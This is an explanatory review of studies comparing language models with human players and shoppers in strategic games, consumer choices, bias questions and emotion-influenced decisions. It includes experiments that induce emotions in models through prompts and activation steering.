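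But a player who reasons all the way to equilibrium will usually lose. If the group averages 36, the winning number is 24. A choice of 0 misses it by 24 and loses to every whole number from 1 to 47, while the level-2 choice of 22.2 misses by less than 2. To win, a player has to think about one step further than the others do, and can lose by going either too far or not far enough.

### How people play

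In Nagel's *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (1995), students averaged 27.1 when the fraction was one half and 36.7 when it was two thirds. Nobody chose 0, and only 6% chose a number below 10. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) reports that people's most common answers are at levels 1 and 2. Practice at thinking ahead in another game seems to help little. About 6,000 chess players averaged 32.2 in one contest, according to ChessBase's *6000 chess players took part in our beauty contest*.

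Someone who works out that 0 is the equilibrium may still pick a high number because they doubt that others will work it out, so a high number doesn't prove poor reasoning. Antoni Bosch-Domènech and colleagues found many such people among newspaper readers who entered a contest and explained their choices. Almost half of those who commented argued that 0 was the equilibrium, but 80% of that group chose something else because they expected other readers to miss it.

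This excuse doesn't apply in a game with two players. The target, two thirds of the average, is below the midpoint between the two numbers, so the lower number is always closer to it. If one player chooses 0 and the other 50, the average is 25 and the target is 16.7, which is 16.7 away from 0 and 33.3 away from 50. Choosing 0 therefore wins or ties whatever the opponent does. Game theorists call such a choice weakly dominant, meaning that it never does worse than any alternative and sometimes does better.

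Even so, only 10% of students and 37% of professionals at economics and psychology conferences chose 0 in the experiment in *The Two-Person Beauty Contest* (Grosskopf and Nagel, 2008). In a companion paper, *Rational Reasoning or Adaptive Behavior?* (Grosskopf and Nagel, 2007), pairs of students played ten rounds. By the last round, 74% of those who saw each other's numbers after every round chose 0, compared with 25% of those who got no feedback. Grosskopf and Nagel conclude that most players' own reasoning is limited, and that this explains more than their doubts about other people's reasoning.

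### Five models in sixteen versions of the game

In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) replaced one participant in earlier experiments with a language model. They tested five models in 16 scenarios that varied the fraction, the number of players and the description of the opponents. Each model answered every scenario 50 times, always in a new conversation, and explained its choice. The prompt didn't mention a prize.

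The table covers the six scenarios for which Alekseenko and colleagues had exact human averages. Each winning number is the human average multiplied by the fraction, and all the other numbers are average choices.

| Opponents and game | People | Winning number | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 18 players, one half | 27.1 | 13.5 | 12.7 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
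| Students, 18 players, two thirds | 36.7 | 24.5 | 16.2 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| First-year students, 18 players, two thirds | 29.3 | 19.5 | 20.6 | 26.1 | 23.7 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
| Game theory conference, 18 players, two thirds | 19.0 | 12.7 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 21.6 | 7.4 | 0.7 |
| First-year students, 2 players, two thirds | 35.6 | lower choice wins | 21.7 | 26.0 | 23.6 | 22.6 | 18.7 |
| Economics or psychology conference, 2 players, two thirds | 21.7 | lower choice wins | 13.9 | 16.5 | 19.5 | 5.5 | 0.9 |

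The models' averages were lower than the human averages in 28 of the 30 comparisons. The exceptions were GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini when compared with the game theory conference.

All five models adjusted to the game and the opponents in the expected direction. They chose lower numbers when the fraction was one half than when it was two thirds, and lower numbers against conference audiences than against students. They also chose lower numbers against people with high scores on the cognitive reflection test, which measures how well people resist a tempting wrong answer. When the fraction was two thirds, Claude averaged 8.5 against high scorers and 27.9 against low scorers.

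Some of these adjustments were too large. In the 18-player games, the average human choice was about 10 points lower at the game theory conference than among first-year students, while Gemini's average fell by 16 points and Llama's by 15. Both models chose as if game theorists would play much closer to the theory than they actually did.

### Whether the models overestimate people

Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that the models tend to treat their competitors as more sophisticated than human players do. The models' choices fit this conclusion because they imply lower group averages than students' choices do. The average student in Nagel's two-thirds game chose 36.7, which would be the winning number if the group averaged 55. GPT-4o's 22.0 implies a group average of 33, and Llama's 2.8 implies about 4.

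The group actually averaged 36.7, so GPT-4o's implied forecast was much closer than the students' own, while Llama's was far too low. Across the four 18-player games, the models' averages were below the winning number in 11 of 20 cases and above it in the other nine. All five models were too low in Nagel's two-thirds game, as if people reasoned further than they do. Llama was too low in every game, but GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were too high in the other three. The models clearly play lower numbers than people, but the evidence that they overestimate how far people think ahead is strong for Llama and mixed for the rest.

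The prompt makes the results harder to interpret because it gave the models two tasks, winning and imitating their opponents. It described how to win, but also told each model that it belonged to the same group as its opponents and had "the same skills, knowledge, level of intelligence, education". In Nagel's two-thirds game, the best answer for winning is 24.5, while accurate imitations of students should average 36.7. The models imitated people poorly. Their averages were statistically indistinguishable from the human ones, at the 1% level, in only two of the 30 comparisons.

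The models' answers also varied too little. Claude's choices in Nagel's two-thirds game had a standard deviation of 2.6, compared with 17.3 for students in a later three-player version. If simulated players all reason to about the same level, the simulation will leave out both the people who pick 60 and the few who pick 0. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) therefore compares the whole spread of models' choices with published human data, and reports that the models did not update their beliefs during a game.

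### The missed dominant strategy

Alekseenko and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the models' 500 explanations for the two-player games, and it found none that explained why 0 can never do worse than another number. This method is weak because it relies on one model to judge explanations, including its own. An explanation can also leave out something that influenced the choice. Llama averaged 0.9 against the conference audience, so it must have chosen 0 almost every time. Its average and standard deviation fit 48 choices of 0 and two of 22.

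The models' choices are better evidence. A player who saw that 0 always wins or ties would choose it against anyone, but Llama averaged 18.7 against first-year students, and the other four models averaged between 21.7 and 26.0. The models adjusted to their opponents even though the opponent doesn't affect the best choice. Most people make the same mistake, so a model should make it when imitating people but not when giving advice.

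Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025), in *Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames*, also ran the two-player game and disguised its description to make the models less likely to recognise it. None of their four models ever chose 0. But not all language models fail this way. OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview played almost exactly as a fully rational player would in the two-player test in Kader and Lee's (2025) *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*.

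### Why other studies find shallower reasoning

Some researchers have found that models reason less deeply than people. In *Game-theory behaviour of large language models*, Lu (2025) placed several types of model agent at levels 0 to 1 in the number-guessing game, below the usual human results. The agents' choices moved towards 0 over repeated rounds, as people's do.

Model size explains some of the disagreement. Alekseenko and colleagues also tested Llama models of five sizes. In Nagel's two-thirds game, the smallest, with 1 billion parameters, averaged 53.0, and the largest, with 405 billion, averaged 17.7. The model with 3 billion parameters came closest to the students' 36.7, averaging 38.7. A model can match a human average just by playing badly, and this match was probably luck, because the model's average rose to 41.0 when the fraction was one half, while the students' fell to 27.1.

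Familiarity with the game also seems to matter. Kader and Lee tested three standard models and three reasoning models on the familiar two-thirds game, then on versions with different rules. From 100 answers per model, they estimated the average number of reasoning steps, using a version of the levels in which each player expects the others to be a mixture of all lower levels. GPT-4 averaged 2.4 steps in the familiar game, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 2.9. With a fraction of one half, these figures fell to 0.6 and 1.5. With four thirds, where the reasoning leads up towards 100, both fell to zero. Of the reasoning models, only o1-preview stayed above zero, at about one step.

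Kader and Lee suggest that the models' training text mostly covered versions of the game in which the numbers go down. Their estimates for human players are too imprecise for a close comparison with the models. In the one-half game, the plausible range runs from 0 to 2.1 steps. The fall in the models' scores is clearer, and a player who had worked out the principle should not have struggled to apply it when the numbers go up.

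The money request game is a less familiar test of the same skill. Two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20 shekels. Asking for 20 is level 0, 19 is level 1, 18 is level 2, and so on. *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used this game because models were less likely to have memorised it. In it, models thought fewer steps ahead than people. Kader and Lee got a similar result with six models. People were mainly at levels 2 and 3, but only one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, showed much reasoning beyond level 1. All six had correctly answered questions about the rules, so they did not simply misunderstand the game.

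A low level in this game can also reflect caution. Asking for 20 guarantees 20 shekels, while asking for 18 pays more on average only if the opponent is more than 10% likely to ask for 19. A player who expects opponents to be unpredictable may reasonably take the 20. The number-guessing game has no such safe choice, so a model could score lower in the money request game without reasoning any less.

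The same model can give very different results in the same game. GPT-4o's choices averaged 26.0 against first-year students in Alekseenko and colleagues' two-player game, but 11.2 in Trencsenyi and colleagues' version. The description of the players can't explain the whole gap, because GPT-4o still averaged 14.0 when Trencsenyi and colleagues gave it the profile of a first-year student. Their program also made the model predict the opponent's number before choosing its own, which may have encouraged an extra step of reasoning. Small changes in wording can matter too, as when Alekseenko and colleagues rewrote their prompt with synonyms and GPT-4o mini's average in Nagel's two-thirds game rose from 22.2 to 33.5. A level measured with one prompt is therefore weak evidence of how a model will play elsewhere.

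Reasoning more deeply would not necessarily help a model against people. In *Colonel Blotto*, another strategic game, players divide a fixed budget among several contests and try to outspend their opponents in as many as possible. *Not Yet* (2026) describes a tournament of this game in which people beat language models. The best strategies came from judging well how deeply to reason, not from reasoning as deeply as possible. Most earlier studies of this skill had models play other models, according to *BehaviorBench* (2026), which instead scores models against records of people playing the number-guessing game.

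### When people know they are playing a machine

Records of people playing each other may also be a poor guide to how they play against an AI system. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played a three-player game with a fraction of two thirds and a £3 prize, once against two other students and once against ChatGPT and Claude. Their average choice was 29 against people and 23 against the models. The share who chose 0 was 4% against people and 15% against the models.

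Of the 11 students who chose 0 against the models, six said they expected the models to reason their way to 0. Another four expected the models to cooperate by choosing 0, so that everyone would share the prize.

Both expectations were wrong, because ChatGPT and Claude had each chosen 50 when Barak and Costa-Gomes gave them the game two months earlier. The mistake didn't hurt the students' chances, since any number below 50 beats two opponents who choose 50. In a larger group with varied opponents, the same mistake could easily make a player lose.

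The students always played against people first, so some of the change may have come from practice. In one of the four sessions, the three-player game against people was the first task. Without that session, the difference in averages shrinks from 6 points to 4 and is no longer statistically significant, and the rise in choices of 0, from 6% to 17%, is only marginally significant. The experiment also used models from 2023, and people's expectations may have changed since.

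If the effect is real, a forecast of how people will bid or negotiate must account for who they think their opponent is. A model trained on Nagel's sessions would have learned that nobody chooses 0, so it would have failed to predict that about one in seven of the students who thought they were playing against chatbots chose it.

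## Choosing between a cheap and an expensive product

A shopper choosing between two jars of jam only has to decide whether the better one is worth the higher price, without calculating odds or outguessing opponents. Even so, she may buy the expensive jar at a farm shop and the cheap one at a supermarket. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) found that a change of setting also shifts language models' choices, but mostly not in the way a recent theory predicts for people.

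### Treats and chores

*A Cognitive Theory of Reasoning and Choice* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a shopper first works out what kind of purchase she is making by comparing it with past ones. A fancy jar of jam on a wooden tasting board resembles occasions when she enjoyed good food, so she sees the purchase as a treat. A plain jar in a supermarket aisle resembles past errands, so she sees it as a chore. Consumer researchers call these hedonic and functional purchases. The setting changes how much attention she pays to quality and to price, even though it gives her no new information about the jam.

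Sun and colleagues write the value of a product as

value = α_Q × quality − α_P × price

where α_Q and α_P are the weights the shopper puts on quality and price. Suppose the standard jar costs $3 and has a quality of 12, while the fancy jar costs $7 and has a quality of 15. If the shopper gives both features a full weight of 1, the standard jar scores 9 and the fancy jar 8, so she buys the standard one.

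If she thinks of the purchase as a treat, the weight on price might fall to 0.5. The standard jar then scores 12 − 1.5 = 10.5 and the fancy jar 15 − 3.5 = 11.5, so she buys the fancy one. If she thinks of it as a chore, the weight on price stays at 1 and the weight on quality might fall to 0.5. The standard jar then scores 6 − 3 = 3 and the fancy jar 7.5 − 7 = 0.5, so she buys the standard one. She would pay up to $2 for an extra point of quality if she saw the purchase as a treat, but only 50 cents if she saw it as a chore.

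Experience also affects which category people pick, because they more readily use one they have used often. Someone who grew up poor has had to think about prices many times and may keep doing so after their income rises. Bordalo and colleagues also cite a 2003 study by Kirk Wakefield and Jeffrey Inman, in which people were less sensitive to price when they saw a product as something bought for pleasure.

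### The same choice from a different cause

Another shopper could make the same choices without changing her weights. She always gives quality and price a weight of 1, but adds a bonus of 2 points to the fancy jar when she wants a treat. At the farm shop, the fancy jar scores 8 + 2 = 10 and beats the standard jar's 9. At the supermarket she adds no bonus, so she buys the standard jar.

If the price of the fancy jar rises to $8.50, the two shoppers choose differently. The first still buys it at the farm shop, because it scores 10.75 and the standard jar scores 10.5. The second switches to the standard jar, because the fancy one now scores 8.5 and the standard one scores 9. A shopkeeper who had watched them only at the old price would have expected them to react the same way.

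A language model can match a human bias without sharing its cause. To test whether the cause is the same, researchers have to vary the products' prices and qualities as well as the setting.

### How the benchmark works

Sun and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write descriptions and prices for 100 products, each in five versions from budget to luxury. They left out brand names and had GPT 5.4 rate the quality of each description from 0 to 100. Each question paired two neighbouring versions of a product, such as a graphite fishing reel at $29.99 and an aluminium one at $69.99. The more expensive version typically cost a little over twice as much.

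The two descriptions followed either a neutral sentence or one of ten cues. The cues form five pairs, shown here as they appeared for a chef's knife.

| What the cue varies | Treat version | Chore version |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for shopping | Curious about knives and considering an upgrade | Old knife is worn and needs replacing "without overpaying" |
| Shop | Curated page with staff notes on quality | Comparison page sorted by price |
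| Payment | Gift card | Ordinary bank account |
| Justification | Small reward after a demanding project | Ordinary purchase with no special reason |
| Focus | How the knife would improve cooking | How to complete the purchase and compare the options |

The researchers measured sensitivity to price by keeping the descriptions fixed and multiplying the premium product's price by ten factors between 1 and 2. They measured sensitivity to quality by keeping the prices fixed and using five slightly different descriptions of the premium product. Including the original questions, there were 140,800 questions per model.

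Ten of the 12 models reveal the probabilities behind their answers. For these, the researchers calculated the log odds of choosing the premium product, a number that is zero when both answers are equally likely and rises as the premium one becomes likelier. They then fitted an equation which, without its controls, is

log odds = β_H × T + β_R × log r + β_HR × T × log r

T is 1 for a treat cue and 0 for a chore cue. In the price questions, r multiplies the premium price, and in the quality questions it is the ratio of the two quality scores. β_H works like the second shopper's bonus. β_R is the model's sensitivity to price or quality under a chore cue, and β_HR is how much that sensitivity changes under a treat cue.

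The theory predicts a positive β_HR in both sets of questions. With a treat cue, a higher price should lower the model's probability of choosing a product by less, and higher quality should raise it by more.

### What the models did

Every model chose the premium product more often with treat cues than with chore cues, and the average model was more than twice as likely to choose it with treat cues. The models already leaned towards the premium product with a neutral sentence, and most of the difference came from chore cues making them choose it less often.

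Under the treat cue, the model became less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality, as predicted, in only 26% of the combinations of model and cue. Both sensitivities moved the opposite way in 12%. In the other 62%, only one moved as predicted, because the model became either more sensitive to both price and quality or less sensitive to both.

Testing ten models on five pairs of cues gave 100 shifts in sensitivity, of which 57 went in the predicted direction. About 50 would be expected by chance. No model matched the prediction for every pair of cues. Six of the ten models matched it for the shop cues, the most for any pair, and none matched it for the cues about the reason for shopping.

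The 62% is less damaging to the theory's main claim than it looks, because that claim is about the weight of quality relative to price. A count of shifts in the sensitivity to each feature does not show how often that relative weight rose. A cue that makes a model more decisive will increase its sensitivity to both price and quality, even if quality gains weight relative to price.

Under both kinds of cue, every model was less likely to choose the premium product when its relative price was higher and more likely to choose it when its relative quality was higher, so the choices were not random. On average, doubling the relative price made the models 15 percentage points less likely to choose the premium product, and doubling the relative quality made them 44 points more likely.

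The models also behaved as if they sorted purchases into categories. In a separate experiment, Sun and colleagues showed seven open models eight example purchases, each with a cue but no choice, and then asked a question without a cue. The models chose the premium product 49% of the time when all eight examples had chore cues and 74% when all eight had treat cues. Cues had the most effect on products that were neither clearly functional, like dish soap, nor clearly hedonic, like watercolour paints.

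A fixed bonus like the second shopper's can't explain these results either, because it would move the log odds by the same amount each time, and the cues moved them more when a model had been unsure of its neutral answer. The evidence fits the theory's first step, classifying the purchase, better than its second, reweighting price and quality.

Limited attention partly explains context effects in people. If a similar limit affected language models, the effects should shrink in larger models and in models that reason at length, but they did not reliably do so. The two largest Qwen 3 models were less sensitive to cues than the two smallest, but the largest Gemma 3 model was about three times as sensitive as the smallest. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were more sensitive than the largest Qwen 3 model. Step-by-step reasoning did not reduce the effect of cues in any of the four Qwen 3 models and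 significantly increased it in two.

Reasoning helped with the focus cues, which are almost instructions about what to consider. All four Qwen 3 models shifted both sensitivities as predicted with these cues, but only when they reasoned first. Reasoning had an inconsistent effect with the other cues.

### Bias or good advice

Every question was written in the shopper's voice and ended "Which option should I choose?" A model that recommends the cheaper knife to someone who wants a replacement "without overpaying" is following the shopper's wishes, and a shop assistant would do the same. The answers may therefore reflect what a model infers about the shopper rather than its own bias. Sun and colleagues raise this possibility and suggest that it may explain why the leading commercial models were the most sensitive to context.

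The payment cues are the best test of bias because they reveal the least about what the shopper wants. She keeps any money she doesn't spend, so a gift card is worth about as much to her as cash. These cues had the smallest effect. The gift card raised the share of premium choices by 36%, while the justification cues, which include describing the purchase as "a reasonable treat", raised it by 248%. Much of the apparent bias may therefore be reasonable advice based on what the cues suggest she wants.

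The human side of the comparison is even weaker. No people answered these questions, so there is no human score to show whether 26% is low. The predictions about people come from the theory and from earlier studies that used other products and wording. Sun and colleagues note that context effects can vary between individuals and problems, so a group of shoppers might also fail to shift both sensitivities for every cue.

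Some economists instead attribute unstable choices to noise in how people perceive payoffs and probabilities, with no change in the weights. Others argue that advertising and past consumption change what people enjoy, not just what they notice. Bordalo and colleagues reply that noise would spread a person's judgements around one value, whereas in experiments on probability people jump between two values. But their theory does not explain where the categories come from. Andrei Shleifer co-wrote both the theory and the test on language models, so an independent test with human participants would be valuable.

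### Questions of preference and questions of belief

In *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026), Bini, Cong and colleagues compared models with people on a wider range of biases. They gave 12 models sixteen questions from psychology experiments, six about preferences and ten about beliefs. The GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama models they tested were released between 2022 and 2024, at least two generations before those of late 2026.

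One preference question has two parts. In the first, you receive $1,000 and choose between another $500 for certain and a 50% chance of another $1,000. In the second, you receive $2,000 and choose between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. In both parts, the certain option leaves you with $1,500, and the gamble leaves you with either $1,000 or $2,000, with equal probability. Most people take the certain option in the first part and gamble in the second. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same in all 100 of their attempts, while Llama 3 70B always took the certain option.

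The table shows how many questions the four leading models answered in a mostly human-like or mostly rational way. A human-like answer is the mistake that most people make. A rational answer follows expected utility for preferences and the rules of probability for beliefs.

| Model | Preferences: human-like | Preferences: rational | Beliefs: rational |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 8 of 10 |
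| Claude 3 Opus | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 8 of 10 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 10 of 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 5 of 10 |

All four models avoided the gambler's fallacy every time. None ever gave the human answer to the question about overweighting small probabilities, although that habit is central to prospect theory.

Compared with older models, these four were 27 percentage points more likely to give human-like answers about preferences and 41 points more likely to give rational answers about beliefs. Ge and colleagues found that later reasoning models choose among gambles much as if they were calculating expected value, so the trend toward human-like preferences should not be extended to current models.

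Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human ratings made the models' preferences more human, and that more data and computing power improved the models' beliefs, but they tested neither idea. The models may also have memorized the questions, which all come from published research. That research usually gives the correct answer to a question about beliefs, but reports what most people chose in a question about preferences. A model that repeated this text would therefore answer belief questions correctly and preference questions as most people do.

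A forecasting task is harder to complete from memory. The models saw a chart of 40 values from a random process and predicted later ones. People in the original experiment expected each value to resemble the one before it more than it did. The larger models mostly avoided this error when forecasting one step ahead, but made it when forecasting five steps ahead. When Bini and colleagues told these models more about the process, the error appeared in their one-step forecasts too. The same information had made no difference to people's forecasts.

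Attempts to correct the models' biases had little success. Telling a model to act as a rational investor made rational answers about 4 points more common on preference questions. Adding a summary of prospect theory, with a warning to avoid the mistakes it describes, made rational answers 29 points less common on the three questions about that theory. A person given the same warning probably wouldn't make the mistakes more often.

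### From matching choices to predicting them

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) cites several studies in which models put logical consistency ahead of emotion and bias, much like the rational agent of economics textbooks. The near-rational choices that some models make between gambles are consistent with those findings, but the results of the shopping experiment and the preference questions are not, because changing the setting or wording often changes the models' answers.

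*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) reports that 12 models avoided options that were worse in every respect, but that their preferences changed with the prompt. A model can obey some rules of consistent choice and break others, so a developer who finds it logical in one task can't assume it will be logical in the next.

The same caution applies to a model that seems human. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) found that models told to act like people reproduced human biases, but in most cases did not match how those biases changed when the task took more mental effort. *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026) found that telling models outright to be prone to bias made them exaggerate it in every case.

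A retailer testing a new website on simulated shoppers could run into this problem. The simulation might correctly predict that a page with staff recommendations sells more premium knives than a page sorted by price, but misjudge how many customers each extra dollar would drive away, which the retailer needs to know to set the price. Sales records from a single price would not reveal the error, so the retailer would have to try several prices on real customers and compare the results with the simulation.

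## Fear, anger and other emotions in decisions

A shopper's mood can change what she buys. After reading about a burglary, she may pay more for a lock than she would have the day before, even though her chance of being burgled is the same. To predict her choice, an AI system needs to work out what she feels and how that feeling affects her decisions.

### How emotion enters a choice

A man is deciding whether to sell his shares after the market has fallen. His losses fill him with dread. Psychologists call this an integral emotion because it is about the options themselves. He is also still angry about a quarrel at breakfast. His anger is an incidental emotion because it has nothing to do with the shares, though it may affect his judgement of them. He also imagines how much he would regret selling just before a recovery. This regret is an anticipated emotion, one he expects to feel later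 if that happens.

Anticipated emotions fit easily into expected utility. Regret lowers the utility he would get from selling too early, and the rest of the calculation stays the same. The dread and the anger are harder to include because he feels them whichever option he takes. They change how likely a further fall seems to him, or how much he minds the prospect. George Loewenstein and colleagues argued in 2001 that when such immediate feelings conflict with a person's own assessment of a risk, the feelings often determine what the person does. A nervous traveller may know that flying is safer than driving and still take the car.

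People are also only moderately good at predicting their feelings, and they predict their usual mood better than its daily ups and downs. *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* compared people's mood forecasts with the moods they later reported. People whose forecasts averaged 10 points higher than other people's went on to report moods about 8 points higher. But when someone expected the next day to be 10 points better than their own usual day, it turned out only about 3 points better.

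### Fear and anger

In *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001), the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner predicted that fear and anger would have opposite effects on decisions. A theory that sorted moods only into good and bad would imply similar effects, since both emotions are unpleasant. Lerner and Keltner argued that each emotion comes with a typical view of the situation, which carries over to unrelated decisions. Frightened people feel uncertain and powerless, while angry people feel sure of what happened and able to do something about it.

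Lerner and Keltner studied people who were fearful or angry by temperament and people in whom they had induced fear or anger. Fearful people gave pessimistic estimates of risk and made cautious choices, while angry people gave optimistic estimates and took more risks. Angry people's estimates were closer to happy people's than to fearful people's.

Lerner and three other researchers repeated the test on 973 Americans after the attacks of 11 September 2001. ScienceNOW's *Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk* (2003) reported that people who were mainly angry generally rated the risk of further attacks lower than people who were mainly afraid, and supported tougher policies.

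The effect also appears when people bet real money, but its direction depends on where the risk comes from. Kugler, Connolly and Ordóñez (2012), in *Emotion, Decision, and Risk*, compared lotteries with games in which the risk came from another person's behaviour. Angry participants took more risks than fearful ones in the lotteries and fewer in the games. A forecaster who had learned only that anger makes people take more risks would therefore be wrong about the games. Meta-analyses cited by Tak and colleagues support the general pattern for fear and anger, but the effects vary from task to task.

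### The hot-cold empathy gap

Loewenstein used the term "hot-cold empathy gap" for calm people's failure to foresee how a strong feeling will change their choices. In the best-known experiment, reported in *The heat of the moment* (2006), Ariely and Loewenstein asked 35 male students about sexual decisions, some while aroused and some while not. The students answered on a scale from 0 (no) to 100 (yes). When asked whether they would always use a condom with a new partner whose history they did not know, they averaged 88 when calm and 69 when aroused. When asked whether they would tell a woman they loved her to improve their chances of sex, they averaged 30 when calm and 51 when aroused.

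Students answered the same questions in both states, and most of the questions were about situations in which they would be aroused. Ariely and Loewenstein point out that students who understood the effect of arousal could have allowed for it in the answers they gave while calm.

This small study recorded only what young men said they would do. A later thesis, *Love on the Brain*, also found that arousal affected sexual decisions, but less than in the original study. Imhoff and Schmidt repeated the experiment with women included and under closer laboratory control, and found the effect in both sexes, but only for sexual questions. Together, these studies support a real gap, but probably a smaller one than the 2006 averages suggest.

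The gap also affects predictions about strangers. Leaf Van Boven and Loewenstein asked people at a gym to imagine hikers lost without food or water. Of those who had just exercised, 92% thought the hikers would suffer more from thirst than from hunger, compared with 61% of those who had not yet started.

There is reason to distrust written accounts of heated decisions, since people usually write them before or after they feel the emotion. A man who lost his temper and resigned on the spot may write a month later that he had been considering a change for some time. He no longer feels the anger, so he underestimates its effect, and he also wants to appear sensible.

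*Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition* found that people think better of decisions made by deliberation than of those made by intuition. When the researchers put the same questions to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 240 times each, the models' average ratings differed from people's by only about half a point on an 11-point scale. The researchers think the models probably picked up this preference from text.

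People can approve of deliberation and still remember a quarrel accurately, so these ratings don't prove that text misreports heated choices. Many people also write while they are furious, but their posts usually describe the anger in more detail than the decision, and rarely give the odds, the stakes and the option the writer turned down. A model could learn much more from such posts about how angry people talk than about how they make risky choices.

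### The Iowa Gambling Task

The neurologist Antonio Damasio argued that people need emotion to decide well. He had studied patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region near the midline in the lower front of the brain. They kept their intelligence but showed little emotion, and they often made ruinous decisions about work, money and friends. Damasio proposed that people learn bodily reactions to good and bad outcomes, and that these reactions, which he called somatic markers, steer their decisions before they have finished reasoning.

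In 1994 Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues published a card game to test this. Players start with $2,000 of play money and draw 100 cards from four decks. Each card pays $100 in decks A and B and $50 in C and D, but some cards also carry a penalty. The penalties total $1,250 per ten cards in A or B and $250 in C or D, so ten cards from A or B lose $250 overall, while ten from C or D gain $250. Healthy players gradually moved to C and D. Patients with the brain damage kept returning to A and B.

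A 1997 experiment measured sweating in ten healthy players and six patients. The healthy players began to sweat when about to reach for a bad deck, and began avoiding those decks, before they could explain why. Three of them chose well without ever working out how the decks differed, while three of the patients worked it out and still chose badly. Bechara and colleagues concluded that a bodily signal had guided the healthy players and that the patients lacked it.

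Critics found simpler explanations. In 2004, Tiago Maia and James McClelland questioned players in more detail and found that those who chose well could nearly always say which decks were better, so they may not have needed an unconscious signal. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah noticed that decks A and B begin with a run of gains, so players learn to prefer them and then have to unlearn that preference. When they rearranged the cards so that losses came early, patients with the same kind of damage played as well as healthy people. The patients may therefore struggle to abandon a choice that used to pay. Healthy people don't always play well either, and many prefer deck B, where the penalty is large but rare.

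*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* compared five language models with 120 people on this game, with the instructions reworded and the payoffs changed so that the models could not rely on published descriptions. All five models chose the good decks more often than people did. Four of them came close to two standard algorithms that track the average payoff of each option and occasionally try the others.

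Those algorithms have no bodies or emotions, so a high score is no evidence that a model has anything like a somatic marker. It also doesn't refute Damasio, because people may solve the problem differently.

In the last ten rounds, people divided their choices about equally between the two good decks. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the one with rarer penalties, while o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 preferred the one with smaller, more frequent penalties. All five models learned faster than people and stuck more consistently to what they had learned. A simulation of customers built on these models would underestimate how long real customers keep going back to a bad deal.

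### Giving a model an emotion

Tak and colleagues tried to change models' choices by inducing emotions in them. Most of their results come from Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model with 4 billion parameters. They offered it a choice between a sure sum of $10 to $100 and a gamble whose expected value was 5% to 15% higher or lower. For example, it might choose between $20 for certain and a 40% chance of $55, which is worth $22 on average. If the prize were $45 instead, the gamble would be worth $18.

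Without any emotion, the model almost always took gambles like the first and refused those like the second. Its choices switched sharply where the expected values were equal.

The researchers then instructed the model to pretend to be a person feeling a particular emotion. When pretending to be afraid, it almost never gambled, however good the gamble was. Describing the fear as mild made little difference. When pretending to be angry, it gambled even when the gamble was worth less than the sure sum. Fear and anger also shift people's choices in these directions, but frightened people don't stop gambling altogether.

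The model's written reasoning suggests why the effect was so extreme. In one trace, the larger Qwen3-8B wrote that the user wanted it to act afraid and that fear makes people want security, then chose $100 today over $105 tomorrow. In another, where it was told to be angry, it wrote that it was indifferent between $20 and $30. The model may have been acting out each emotion based on which way fear and anger push people's choices, without having learned how far.

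The second method was to alter the model's internal activations, the lists of numbers that represent the text as the model processes it. From comments that people had labelled by emotion, the researchers calculated a direction in these numbers that corresponded to fear, say. While the model was writing, they added it at two of the model's layers:

h′ = h + β × v / ‖v‖

Here h is the original list of numbers, v is the direction for the emotion, ‖v‖ is its length and β sets the strength. The prompt did not mention fear.

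This produced milder and more human-like changes. With fear added, the model gambled less, but still gambled more often when the gamble was better. As the researchers raised the strength, its loss aversion rose from about 1 (no loss aversion) to about 1.5. Sadness made it less averse to gambles with unknown odds, as some studies have found in people, while telling it to act sad made it slightly more averse.

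Altering activations was also less reliable. The effects were smaller and differed between models and tasks, and when the alterations were strong, the models' choices stopped following the payoffs. In one trace, Qwen3-8B repeated that it was shaking and lost track of whether to pick the better or the worse option.

The two methods had mixed success outside gambling. Both made the model reject unfair offers more often when sad or disgusted, as people do. Neither reproduced the finding that anger makes people less generous towards welfare recipients. Even without emotion, the model sometimes behaved unlike people. It would pay $7.89 on average for ordinary objects such as a mug but sell them for $5.17, while people typically ask more for something they own than they would pay for it.

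Tak and colleagues measured the models' own choices and had no human participants, so their study is only indirect evidence of how well models understand people. The instruction to pretend comes closest to a prediction, since the model has to act on some idea of what a frightened person does. Under that instruction, Qwen3-4B's choices shifted in the right direction but much too far. Larger models may be better calibrated, but the largest in the study had 70 billion parameters and dated from 2024.

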